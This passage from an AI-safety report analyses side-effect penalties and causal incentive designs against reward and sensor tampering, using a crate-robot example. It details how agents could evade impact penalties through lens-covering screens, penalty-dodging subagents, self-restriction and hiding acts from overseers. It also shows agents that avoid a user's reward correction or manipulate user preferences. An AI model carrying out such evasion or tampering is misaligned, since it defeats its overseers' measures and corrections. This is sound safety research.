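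The crate robot could get the same result with a simpler device. (This calculation and the later ones for the crate robot are original to this text.) Suppose two auxiliary rewards depend on the camera, one for an image of a full bay and one for an image of an empty bay. The robot can fix a small removable screen over the lens. The screen shows an empty bay for one step and a crate from then on, unless the robot presses a button that keeps the image empty. With γ = 0.9, the attainable utilities are:

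| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After fitting the screen |
|---|---|---|
| image of a full bay | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| image of an empty bay | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |

Fitting the screen incurs no penalty and is worth 9 to the robot. Taping up a removable paper picture is worth 10 − 2λ/19, and so is pushing the crate in if it can come back out. If it can't, pushing is worth 10 − 11λ/19. The robot therefore fits the screen at any λ above 9.5. Raising λ further never deters it, so designers who start with a high λ and lower it will see the camera show a crate from the outset.

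The delay of one step works because the formula compares single actions. If the penalty also counted the auxiliary reward collected over several idle steps, it would detect this screen, and the robot would need something closer to Demski's device to avoid the penalty.

Auxiliary rewards for the true state of the lens also catch it:

| What the auxiliary rewards depend on | Penalty for a removable picture | Penalty for the screen |
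|---|---|---|
| the crate's true position | 0 | 0 |
| the camera image | 2 | 0 |
| the true states of the crate and the lens | 2 | 2 |

Auxiliary rewards that depend on the camera give some protection against the robot putting a paper picture in front of the lens, but none if the robot designs the picture to avoid the penalty.

Turner's list also includes concealment. Hiding an act lowers the penalty if people would otherwise react in a way that changes what the agent can achieve. Turner saw a benefit in the same mechanism. Being switched off changes nearly every attainable utility, so an AUP agent would avoid doing anything that made people more likely to switch it off. But Turner added that such an agent would still do small bad things if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. The agent could make sure of this by covering a camera.

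### How releasing a powerful agent can score like doing nothing

Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed tracking billions of features of the world, replied to Turner's post within days. Armstrong's argument concerns the 2018 version of AUP, which uses every computable utility function as an auxiliary goal. Each function assigns a score between 0 and 1 to a history of the agent's actions and observations, and functions with shorter programs get more weight. Turner expected an agent to satisfy many of these functions by controlling its own observations. Its success would depend on its resources, so the penalty would track its power.

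The argument goes as follows:

1. Give the agent two extra actions. *Null* has no effect on the world. *Build* creates a *subagent*, a second agent that works for the first.
2. The subagent makes sure that the first agent observes exactly what it would have observed otherwise. Apart from that, it pursues the first agent's goal as hard as it can.
3. Take any utility function and swap "null" and "build" wherever it refers to the first action. The result is another utility function with a program of about the same length, so it has about the same weight.
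4. The same observations follow either action. The agent can therefore satisfy the original function after building exactly as well as it can satisfy the swapped function after null.
5. The penalty adds up the changes over all utility functions. Every change caused by building matches a change caused by null, so the two totals are about equal.

Suppose a light turns green half the time. One utility function gives 1 if the first action was null and the light turns green, and another gives 1 if the first action was build and the light turns green. Null raises the first function's attainable utility from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the second's at 0. Building does the reverse. The total change is 0.5 either way, even though only building releases a powerful agent.

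Turner had proved that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other. Armstrong's example is consistent with this, because building carries a penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the penalty grows with the size of the effect.

Armstrong acknowledged a slight cheat in the set-up. The agent's main goal is also a function of its history, so a goal such as making paperclips has to be defined in terms of the agent's best guess at how many paperclips exist. An agent that remembers building a paperclip-making subagent will guess high, even if it never observes a paperclip.

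The argument also assumes that a single action can create the subagent and that the subagent can control everything its maker observes. The claim that the functions have "about the same weight" further assumes that the swap takes few bits to write down. Each extra bit of program length halves a function's weight, so if the swap takes five bits, the two penalties could differ by a factor of up to 32. That would still be a small difference between the penalties for an idle agent and an unrestrained one.

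To fix this, Armstrong suggested choosing utility functions that measure large changes in the world itself. But this is close to the older proposal of tracking many features, and Turner had hoped to avoid choosing the features. In the crate example, someone had to know that the lens mattered before the penalty could protect it.

### The scrambler

In Armstrong's second example, a trivial act gets a huge penalty. A machine called a scrambler stands between the agent and the rest of the world. Once the agent switches it on, the scrambler replaces each action the agent chooses with another, following a fixed rule the agent knows.

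With four actions numbered 0 to 3, where 0 is doing nothing, the scrambler adds a number to the agent's chosen action and wraps round to 0 after 3. The number depends on the history. If it is 3, choosing action 1 gives 1 + 3 = 4, which wraps round to 0. The agent can always do nothing by choosing the action that the scrambler will turn into 0. Armstrong compared this to translating the agent's actions into another language.

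But the penalty calculation simulates an agent that keeps choosing action 0. With the scrambler on, this simulated agent does many different things, so switching the scrambler on appears to change the future greatly.

Turner replied that the penalty should be high, because the agent has damaged its ability to follow the programmed do-nothing plan. A scrambler that left action 0 alone and swapped only the others would incur almost no penalty. Armstrong accepted the point but thought it suggested that the measure was tracking something slightly different from impact. Armstrong didn't expect the error to cause bad behaviour, except perhaps if a blackmailer threatened to let the scrambler be switched on unless the agent did them a favour.

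The example is relevant to tampering because it shows that the penalty depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. An agent that can arrange for useful things to happen while it does nothing can get them without a penalty.

### Intent verification

In 2018, Turner proposed *intent verification* as a defence. An agent that is really working towards a goal should take only actions that make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Any other action is probably a way around the penalty, so intent verification adds a further penalty of 1.01. The main goal is worth at most 1, so this extra penalty is enough to rule the action out.

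For the crate robot, intent verification vetoes the screen but allows the paper picture. With the screen fitted, the robot can collect 9 of its own reward, the same as if it did nothing. Taping up the picture raises this to 10. The test checks whether an action serves the agent's goal, and the picture passes because the goal here is observed reward. Intent verification can therefore protect the penalty from tampering without protecting the reward sensor.

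This version of the test works only if actions are small. If one action can be as large as "go to the store and buy food", an agent could hide an evasive step inside it. For such cases, Turner suggested allowing the agent only to do nothing or to do whatever an agent with no penalty would do. An unpenalised agent would take over the world directly and wouldn't use resources to build a subagent that is especially good at faking observations. The subagent plan would therefore fail the test, and the ordinary penalty would rule out the direct takeover.

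Armstrong objected that intent verification doesn't distinguish restraint from evasion. For example, an agent that avoids crushing a baby on its way to make coffee gives up a little efficiency. He argued that any plan that stops short of the maximum, if examined in enough detail, contains steps that work against the goal. Turner replied that each step only has to be better than doing nothing, not better than the best possible plan, and that making one paperclip is better than making none.

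Armstrong then imagined a paperclip machine that asks how many clips to make. The agent enters 1, and the machine asks whether it is sure it doesn't want more. Confirming the order of 1 is a bad move for an agent that wants paperclips, and the test cannot distinguish it from accepting an offer to disable the penalty.

The definition of intent verification supports Armstrong here. Suppose the machine can make up to 100 clips. If the agent does nothing for a step, it can still change its order, so 100 clips remain attainable. Once it confirms, only one is. The test compares what remains attainable after each choice, so it vetoes confirming, even though making one clip is a better outcome than making none.

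Another commenter asked whether the test would make an agent wait until the last possible moment. Turner's agent plans within a fixed period, called an epoch. If a task takes three steps and the epoch has ten, starting on the first step makes success no more attainable than starting later. So the test blocks the agent from starting until the eighth step, when waiting longer would mean failure. Turner agreed that this would happen in a fully predictable world where delay has no downside, but expected such cases to be rare. The crate robot wouldn't wait, because every idle step reduces its reward.

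Another critic described an agent that persuades its operator to run a program containing a new agent. The new agent takes over the world, gives the first agent a high reward and keeps the first agent's other attainable utilities at their old levels. Turner again relied on intent verification. The critic replied that if intent verification was enough to make an agent safe, then claiming that AUP and intent verification together would do so wasn't saying much.

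### Handing the work to a helper

In February 2020, Armstrong returned to subagents with examples in small grids. *Appendix* describes a long corridor with a blue button at the far end, which gives the main reward. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and if the robot reaches one, it can teleport anywhere from then on. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting, so approaching a teleporter raises the attainable utility and incurs a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a teleporter.

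The robot can do better by building a second robot from parts lying nearby. It stays two moves from a teleporter while it builds, so its attainable utility never changes. It then does nothing forever, and the second robot teleports to the blue button. If the reward requires the first robot to be at the button, the second can carry it there.

The stepwise baseline makes this easy because it replaces the agent's latest action with doing nothing. An agent that really does nothing therefore never incurs a penalty, whatever its subagent does. Only building the subagent could incur one. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong avoids that penalty too by programming the subagent to wait two turns before it acts. During those turns the agent could still pursue the auxiliary reward directly, so what it could achieve has not changed.

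A crate robot could use a helper in this way to cover its camera. Suppose that four auxiliary rewards depend on the true states of the crate and the lens, that the crate can't come back out, and that the tape is permanent. Pushing the crate or taping the lens directly is then worth 10 − 11λ/38. But the robot could build a helper that waits two steps and then tapes the lens, but gives up if the robot moves first. This leaves all four attainable utilities unchanged. If the first taped image arrives on the fifth step, the plan is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, whatever the value of λ. The robot prefers this plan to pushing the crate when λ is above about 12.

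Under the inaction baseline, which compares the world with one in which the robot never acted, the permanent tape would incur a penalty on every step. The robot can no longer earn the reward for a clear lens, no matter who taped it. Krakovna had pointed out that the choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure, and Armstrong worked through the combinations:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
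|---|---|---|
| changes in a list of facts about the world | a subagent defeats it | holds |
| lost abilities, as in relative reachability | a subagent defeats it | holds |
| gained abilities, which AUP also counts | a subagent defeats it | a subagent mostly defeats it |

Under the inaction baseline, a ban on becoming able to do something turns into a ban on doing it. For example, AUP could penalise the crate robot for holding open the camera housing, because the robot could then make the camera show two crates. A helper could instead hold the housing open and refuse to let the robot use it to show two crates. The robot then gains no such ability, but the helper can still put up a picture of one crate.

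When a penalty counts both gains and losses in ability, the agent has to keep its abilities constant. Armstrong compares this to someone who wants to keep their spending power steady while carrying little cash. That person can spend the cash and keep a bank card. Similarly, an agent can limit itself but keep a subagent that would help if asked, and then never ask.

Designers can't easily fix this by counting the subagent's abilities as the agent's own, because they would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong imagines a boulder that the agent set rolling past the red button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and a subagent with a fixed program is no freer to turn than the boulder.

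### Can longer simulations catch the helper?

A commenter on Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) argued that longer simulations of inaction, which were meant to catch delayed effects, might also catch a subagent that starts work after a pause. If one auxiliary reward is for being in any state other than the starting one, the agent will earn it in the simulation with a subagent but not in the one without. Building the subagent therefore incurs a penalty, and the designers only have to recognise the starting state.

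Armstrong replied that the penalty also has to be larger than the penalty for useful work done honestly. Designers will choose a λ that lets the agent do something, and a subagent with fine control over its surroundings might incur the smallest penalty. The commenter agreed that the comparison was necessary, and added that the simulations can repeatedly penalise an agent for harmless actions, such as steering a car round bends. This gives the agent another reason to build a subagent and sit still.

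In *(In)action rollouts* (2020), Armstrong argued that a subagent could also get around the simulations if it knew what its maker was doing. It would keep the attainable utilities steady as long as the maker behaved as in the simulation, and would do as it liked otherwise. An idle maker behaves exactly like the simulated one, so the maker would have to signal to the subagent that it wasn't in the simulated case, for example with a tiny movement that carried almost no penalty.

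The commenters doubted that one subagent could keep every auxiliary reward at the right level in every simulated future. Another objection was that the usual theory treats an agent's mind as separate from the world, so a subagent can't read its maker's plans. Armstrong answered that the subagent only needs to react to movement, as the helper does when it gives up on taping the lens. That answer works for a few simple goals. For a large and varied set of auxiliary rewards, Armstrong had a general construction but no working example, and relied on a sufficiently intelligent agent to find one.

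Turner nevertheless called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power the main open challenge for side-effect penalties. An agent does not always need a subagent to exploit this gap. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting itself. In one of Armstrong's grids, a robot that has blocked its own steering can go right past the red button because it can no longer turn towards it.

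### The subagent that restrains its maker

In late February 2020, Turner responded with the version of AUP that uses the agent's own reward as the auxiliary reward. Demski's device and Armstrong's earlier subagents then no longer help the agent, because they rely on treating the two rewards differently.

Armstrong sent Turner a new counterexample, which Turner traced to a commenter named Ofer. In it, the agent programs a subagent to behave differently depending on when the agent finishes building it. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent restrains the agent for one turn and then pursues the reward. If the agent finishes one turn late, the subagent starts pursuing the reward immediately.

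Suppose the subagent will earn a reward of 1 per step once it gets going, and γ = 0.9. On the last building step, the agent can finish or pause:

| Choice | Reward on this step | Reward on the next step | Reward per step after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finish now | 0 | 0, because the subagent restrains the agent | 1 | 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 |
| pause, then finish | 0 | 0, because the agent is still building | 1 | 8.1 |

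Finishing the subagent carries no penalty because it doesn't leave the agent better placed to collect reward than pausing does. Without the built-in delay, finishing now would be worth 9, and the penalty would apply. Once the subagent starts work, the agent can do nothing forever without further penalty. The subagent could produce the observed reward either by delivering crates or by taping lenses.

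Turner's final formula blocks the simplest form of this trick, though apparently neither Turner nor Armstrong pointed this out. If building the subagent is the best available plan but idling for one step is just as good, the agent does nothing under Turner's rule.

The trick does work if some other plan is slightly better. Suppose the agent could also follow a plan worth 8.5. Idling then leaves the agent 8.5 − 8.1 = 0.4 worse off, so the rule no longer applies. Finishing the subagent still has a penalty of zero, while the better plan has a penalty of at least 1.11λ, so the agent chooses the subagent at any λ above about 0.36. This case fits Armstrong's description, which assumes only that building the subagent is close to the best plan.

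Armstrong concluded that the fundamental problem was the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, which lets it redefine what counts as attainable. Turner basically agreed and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive to do this. The problem had survived every revision, which Turner treated as weak evidence that it was harder than the earlier problems. At the end of that series of posts, Turner gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

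## Causal methods that remove the reason to tamper

A side-effect penalty leaves the reward for a faked sensor reading in place and subtracts from it. Causal methods instead change what the agent counts as reward, so that faking a reading gives it no reward. Designers first diagram the ways an action can lead to reward, then look for a way to exclude the unwanted ones from the agent's calculations.

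### Reading incentives off a graph

A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decision problem. It has one kind of node for the agent's decisions, another for the rewards it maximises, and a third for other relevant variables. An arrow from X to Y means that X may influence Y. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

In the diagram for the crate robot, two routes lead from action to reward:

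- action → crate → image → reward
- action → lens → image → reward

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can influence the variable and its reward depends on that influence. An earlier definition in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) required only that the agent would gain from being able to set the variable at will. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that a chess program would then have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

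Their replacement uses a thought experiment in which the agent follows a best policy, but one variable X behaves as though the agent had made some other decision d. The agent has an incentive on X if, for every best policy, some d would change the expected reward. *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes the same idea as splitting the decision into two copies, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the copy that works through X affects the reward.

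The graphical test is much simpler and only checks whether a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that the test is sound and complete for problems with a single decision. If there is no such path, the agent has no incentive to control X, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. If there is a path, some probabilities and rewards would produce an incentive, but the actual ones may not.

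To see why, suppose the crate robot chooses once between pushing the crate in, taping the lens and doing nothing. (This section's calculations for the robot are original to this text.) With γ = 0.9, pushing and taping are each worth 10. If the robot pushes, the camera shows a crate whether the lens is clear or taped, so the lens makes no difference to the reward. Pushing is an optimal policy, so the robot has no instrumental control incentive on the lens, although a path runs through it.

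Suppose the camera sometimes misses a real crate, so pushing is worth only 9. Taping is then the only optimal policy. If the robot tapes but the lens stays clear, as it would if the robot had done nothing, the total falls from 10 to 0. The robot now has an incentive to control the lens, even though the graph has not changed.

The test also gives only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. It can also mislead when several parts of a system adapt to one another. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns to predict reward, and the actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world to get more reward, but it doesn't meet the single-decision definition of having an incentive to do so.

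*MONA* (2025) applies the test to a training method in which the agent optimises each step for its immediate reward and an approval score. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has them only on the state and rewards of the current step. The crate robot would therefore have no reason to print a picture for later use. It could still have a reason to put up a picture it was already holding, unless the approval score penalised that action.

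### The route through a taped lens

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and adding a fifth fake clears its view again. Everitt and colleagues trace the route from tampering to reward as

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

A₁ is the agent's step onto the tile that adds a fake diamond. Θᴼ₂ is the relationship between the world and the camera image, now altered by a picture of a diamond on the lens. O₂ is the image, and R₂ is the reward for the diamonds in it. The intended route is A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, where S₂ is the real arrangement of rocks and diamonds.

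Real diamonds and tampering with the lens both affect the reward through the image, so designers can't disconnect the image from the reward without also removing the reward for real diamonds. They have to stop the agent from reaching the lens, or change the objective so that the agent gets no credit for what it does to the lens.

### Adding a side-effect penalty to the diagram

A side-effect penalty adds another reward node, with a negative value, to the diagram. No published diagram appears to combine a penalty with a sensor the agent can fool, so the analysis here is original to this report.

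New nodes and arrows can't remove a path that already exists. The route from action to lens to image to reward is therefore still open, however large λ is. The penalty also opens a new route through whatever it measures:

| What the penalty measures | New route | What the robot could gain |
|---|---|---|
| the crate's true position | action → crate → penalty | a lower penalty for leaving the crate alone |
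| the lens's true state | action → lens → penalty | a lower penalty for keeping the lens as it is in the baseline |
| the camera image | action → lens → image → penalty | a lower penalty for making the image match the baseline |

If the penalty depends on predictions of what the agent could do later, the agent's later actions are also on the causal path to the penalty. The subagent arguments rely on this.

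A penalty can create an incentive to tamper where none existed. With a perfect camera and no penalty, the robot has no instrumental control incentive on the lens. If the crate can't come back out but the tape can be peeled off, adding an undiscounted relative reachability penalty makes taping the lens the only optimal policy, which gives the robot that incentive.

If the tape is permanent and the crate can come back out, the robot pushes the crate. It again has an incentive to control the lens, but this time to keep it clear, because a taped lens would add to its penalty. The graph is the same in both cases, so designers have to work out the penalties to learn whether the robot will tape the lens or keep it clear.

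### Designs that protect the reward program

Everitt and colleagues describe several ways to remove the incentive for reward function tampering, in which the agent changes the program that computes its reward. The simplest is *current-reward-function optimisation*, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function.

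As a made-up example, suppose a diamond in the goal area is worth 1, a rock is worth −1, and there are one diamond and two rocks. An ordinary agent changes the value of a rock to +1 and collects everything, for a reward of 3 per step instead of 1. A current-reward-function agent scores the same plan with the current values and gets 1 − 2 = −1, so it gains nothing by changing them.

Such an agent may pursue different goals at different times if someone else changes its reward function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account from agents that ignore it. In their example, the reward program wrongly rewards collecting rocks at first, and the user corrects it when the agent walks past. An agent that plans for the change predicts that it would later stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting them. An agent that ignores the change plans as if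 it would always pursue its current goal. It has no reason to avoid the user or to seek out the tiles that change the reward values, so the user corrects it on its way and it collects diamonds.

Which kind is better depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it. The choice of learning algorithm may determine which kind they get, even if they don't choose it deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some versions of a related algorithm, SARSA, may take them into account.

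The guarantee for agents that ignore changes requires the reward function to be *private* and *state-based*. A private reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the reward function, for example, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A state-based reward function scores the state of the world and not the reward function itself. For agents that plan for changes, the reward function must also be uninformative about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction.

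*Direct learning* drops the reward program, at least in principle. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it can't observe, and treats what users tell it as evidence. In the grid, a direct-learning agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, because falsified evidence wouldn't change what the user wants. It may still have an incentive to gather more evidence, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it could interrogate people forcefully to get it.

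Under direct learning, designers have to specify how the evidence relates to the intended reward. The agent can't learn this from data, because it never observes the intended reward. A common approach is to assume that users act roughly rationally to get what they want, but that assumption doesn't cover evidence the agent has corrupted. If the designers get the relationship wrong, the agent may also dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

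A *counterfactual reward function* avoids that problem. The agent works out which reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises that one. If the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have set the program to reward diamonds. It then collects diamonds, whatever has happened to the real program. The agent must learn how users update rewards, and that process must work the same way in the imagined world as in the real one. The agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

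In both designs, the evidence or updates must also be private, and they must not affect the reward or reveal how the world works. Both can take a lot of computing power. Everitt and colleagues suggest that these designs could make an agent more careful about side effects, because an agent that is unsure which reward function it will end up with may plan for several. AUP relies on a similar idea when it preserves the agent's ability to pursue many goals.

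However, protecting the reward program doesn't protect the camera. The crate robot's current program already gives a reward of 1 for an image of a crate, so if the robot uses that program to score the images it expects after taping the lens, taping is still worth 10.

### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

One way to deal with a fooled camera is to let the reward depend on everything the agent has seen and done. Such a reward function could give reward only while the agent follows the right steps. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, those steps are to move up, move right, and then stop. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers know the right steps, programming them directly would usually be easier.

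Their more practical suggestion, which comes from Bill Hibbard, is a *belief-based reward*. An agent that plans ahead keeps a summary of what it thinks the world is like, and the reward function scores this summary instead of the latest image. The camera still informs the agent's beliefs, but covering it doesn't make the agent believe that a crate has moved.

The crate robot always knows which of the four states it is in. With a belief-based reward, pushing is worth 10 and taping is worth 0 because the robot knows the crate is still outside. A side-effect penalty can't make taping attractive here. If pushing has a penalty of p, the robot pushes when λ is below 10/p and does nothing when λ is above it.

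The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One version of the agent's model might encode a 90% chance of the first state and a 10% chance of the second as (0.9, 0.1), while a later version encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function doesn't change too, it will reward the opposite behaviour, so the agent could have a reason to tamper with its model. Designers can remove this reason as before, by having the agent score plans with its current model and ignore the effects of later changes. The guarantee again requires a private model and a fixed reward function.

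Even with a stable model, an agent could look for beliefs that the reward function evaluates incorrectly. The model may also fail to track what the designers care about. If the agent learns its model by predicting future images, it has a reason to track the crate only if some future image could reveal the crate's location. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can clear its view again, so real diamonds still matter for its predictions.

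This suggests that belief-based rewards and reachability penalties have opposite weaknesses for an agent that depends on the same camera as its reward program. If the tape peels off, the reachability penalty is small or zero, but the model still has to track the crate to predict what the camera will show later. If the tape is permanent, the penalty is large, but the model may lose track of the crate.

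### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more general way to remove a causal path from the agent's objective. Designers divide the world into a delicate part and a robust part. The agent gets credit for what it achieves through the robust part but not for what it achieves by changing the delicate part.

Something is delicate if it is both *subtle* and *manipulable*. It is subtle if designers can't easily write a reward for it, either because they can't say which states are better, as with a person's political beliefs, or because they can't enforce the reward. For example, if an agent changes its reward program, the changed program may no longer penalize the change. Something is manipulable if deliberate action can easily do harm through it. A camera lens that a robot can reach is arguably both.

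The agent evaluates an action a in the following steps:

1. Choose a default action ā, such as doing nothing.
2. Predict how the delicate part Z would develop after ā. Call the result Z(ā).
3. Predict how the robust part, and the reward, would develop after a if Z nevertheless followed Z(ā).
4. Take the total reward from that prediction as the value of a.

The *path-specific objective* is thus the expected total of

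U(a, π, Z(ā))

where π is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. In the graph, this removes every arrow from the agent's actions and the robust part into Z. No path leads from the action through Z to the reward any more, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

In step 2, designers can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule of thumb for how Z usually changes, or hold Z fixed. The prediction must not depend on the action the agent is considering, because that dependence would reopen the route.

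Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs are special cases of their scheme. Current-reward-function optimisation treats the reward function as delicate and holds it fixed. Counterfactual reward functions do the same, except that they simulate a safe policy. Decoupled approval also fits the scheme.

For the crate robot, the lens is delicate and everything else is robust. The default is to do nothing, so the robot evaluates each action as if the lens stayed clear. Pushing is therefore worth 10, and taping up the picture and stopping is worth 0.

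### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push the person into the river without a penalty and then take the short route. In this example, the person's position is the delicate part of the state.

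An ordinary agent barges and earns 10. A path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the path. The short way would then be blocked, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues also calculated an "oracle" score that subtracts 11 for barging, but they stress that designers wouldn't have such a score in the cases the method is meant for.

| Agent | What it does | Reward | Oracle score |
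|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | takes the long way, or the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident. It then takes the short way, because the person is no longer on the path and the long way wouldn't help anyone. Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, and it gives a better oracle score than ignoring the change would.

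The same flexibility is a fault in the crate example. Suppose the wind blows a picture of a crate onto the lens and it sticks. If the robot does nothing, the picture stays there, so the robot now evaluates every action as if the lens were covered. The camera shows a crate whatever the robot does, so every action is worth 10. The robot has no reason to push the real crate or remove the picture, and any penalty for pushing would make it stand idle. Designers could prevent this by always evaluating actions as if the lens were in its original, clear state. But in the ice cream example, the equivalent rule would make the agent keep taking the long way even after the person had fallen in.

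### The recommender experiment

The second test simulates a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender earns a reward of 1 whenever a user clicks. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often. All users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst ones. This selection favours recommenders that have made their users' tastes more predictable.

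Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, assuming that a recommender may win loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change people's tastes. They recalculated the scores used for selection as if preferences had developed without the recommender's influence. One version kept preferences at their starting values, another simulated the effect of random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user liked their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

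Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the one that simulated random recommendations did slightly better. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier remedy, which moved recommenders to different users at every step, slowed the drift at first but ended up increasing it.

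However, users' preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, even though it removed the reward for changing them. Users become more interested in what they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same things. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

### Having no reason and paying a price

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of AUP and the future-task method, which discourage an agent from changing the world for any reason. A path-specific agent may change the delicate part by any amount, but gains nothing by doing so.

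The ice cream example shows what difference this makes. Suppose that an ordinary agent has to pay a charge of c for putting the person in the river. Barging is then worth 10 − c, so the agent barges whenever c is below 9. If the ice cream were worth 100, the agent would barge at any c below 99. The right charge depends on the size of the prize, and designers who underestimate the prize will set the charge too low. For the path-specific agent, barging is worth nothing at either prize. (This comparison is the text's own.)

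The drawback is that the agent doesn't try to avoid accidents. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) defines an *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence helps the agent or is only a side effect. A path-specific objective removes the incentive for influence that helps the agent, but can leave the side effects.

For this reason, the delicate part also has to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A website that makes people type a command before they delete their files protects them from accidents but not from an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit systems with this kind of protection by removing the agent's motive to attack.

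Designers can show that something is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that damages it, but proving stability is hard. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward program that can be isolated, or for political beliefs that already withstand competing influences. The assumption fails in their example of a recommender whose most interesting content for a user also happens to radicalise that user, because the recommender will radicalise people without having any incentive to do so.

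The calculation can also go wrong. Except for effects within a single step, experiments can't reveal what would have happened if the action had affected only the robust part, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also need a correct causal graph and some way of observing the delicate part. And because the method changes only the objective, a robot trained on a path-specific objective could still learn a habit of covering lenses. This would be misgeneralisation, in which a system extrapolates from feedback in unintended ways even though the feedback may be correct. Ward, Everitt and colleagues distinguish it from reward hacking in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*.

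### Combining a path-specific objective with a penalty

A penalty could cover the accidents that a path-specific objective ignores, and the path-specific objective would remove the reward for faking that makes penalties backfire. Nobody appears to have tested the combination, so the analysis below is again this report's own.

Suppose the crate robot has three options. It can push the crate in quickly, which earns a reward of 10 but has a 50% chance of permanently knocking the camera off its mount. It can push carefully, which takes one step longer and earns 9. Or it can permanently cover the lens with a picture of five crates, which earns 50. The penalty is 0.5 for moving the crate and 1 for losing the camera's view, and each applies only once. Quick pushing has an expected penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

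| Design | Penalty weight | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| penalty alone | λ below 50 | covers the lens |
| penalty alone | λ above 50 | nothing |
| path-specific objective alone | none | pushes quickly and risks the camera |
| both | λ below 2 | pushes quickly and risks the camera |
| both | λ from 2 to 18 | pushes carefully |
| both | λ above 18 | nothing |

With the penalty alone, no λ produces honest work, because covering the lens with the picture earns 50 units of reward per unit of penalty and careful pushing earns only 18. With both the penalty and a causal method, covering the lens earns nothing and still incurs the penalty, so the penalty only has to outweigh the one unit of reward that the robot gains by rushing. Designers who start with a high λ and lower it gradually will see careful pushing first.

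The combination can fail if the penalty depends on the camera image. Suppose the quick route breaks some glasses, which incurs a penalty of 5, and a careful route around them takes two extra steps. Ignoring any penalty for moving the crate, the quick route is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the careful route 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. But the robot could spend one extra step covering the lens with a picture of an undisturbed room, then take the quick route. The path-specific reward is calculated as if the lens were clear, and the picture hides the broken glasses from the penalty program, so this plan earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot therefore covers the lens. Without the penalty, it would have broken the glasses but left the lens alone.

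Designers can fix this by calculating the penalty, too, as if the lens were clear. Covering the lens then no longer hides the glasses. The plan is worth 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot takes the careful route.

But a penalty calculated this way can't cover damage to the lens, because the calculation is done as if the lens were undamaged. This conflict is unavoidable, because any penalty for affecting the lens creates a path from action to lens to penalty, which is what the graphical test detects. Designers must either remove every incentive on the lens, which leaves accidents unpenalised, or penalise accidents, which gives the robot a reason to control the lens.

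The second choice may be acceptable if the penalty measures the true state of the lens. The robot then gains nothing by faking, and its only incentive is to keep the lens close to the baseline. But if the baseline is the starting state, the robot may also stop a technician from replacing the camera.

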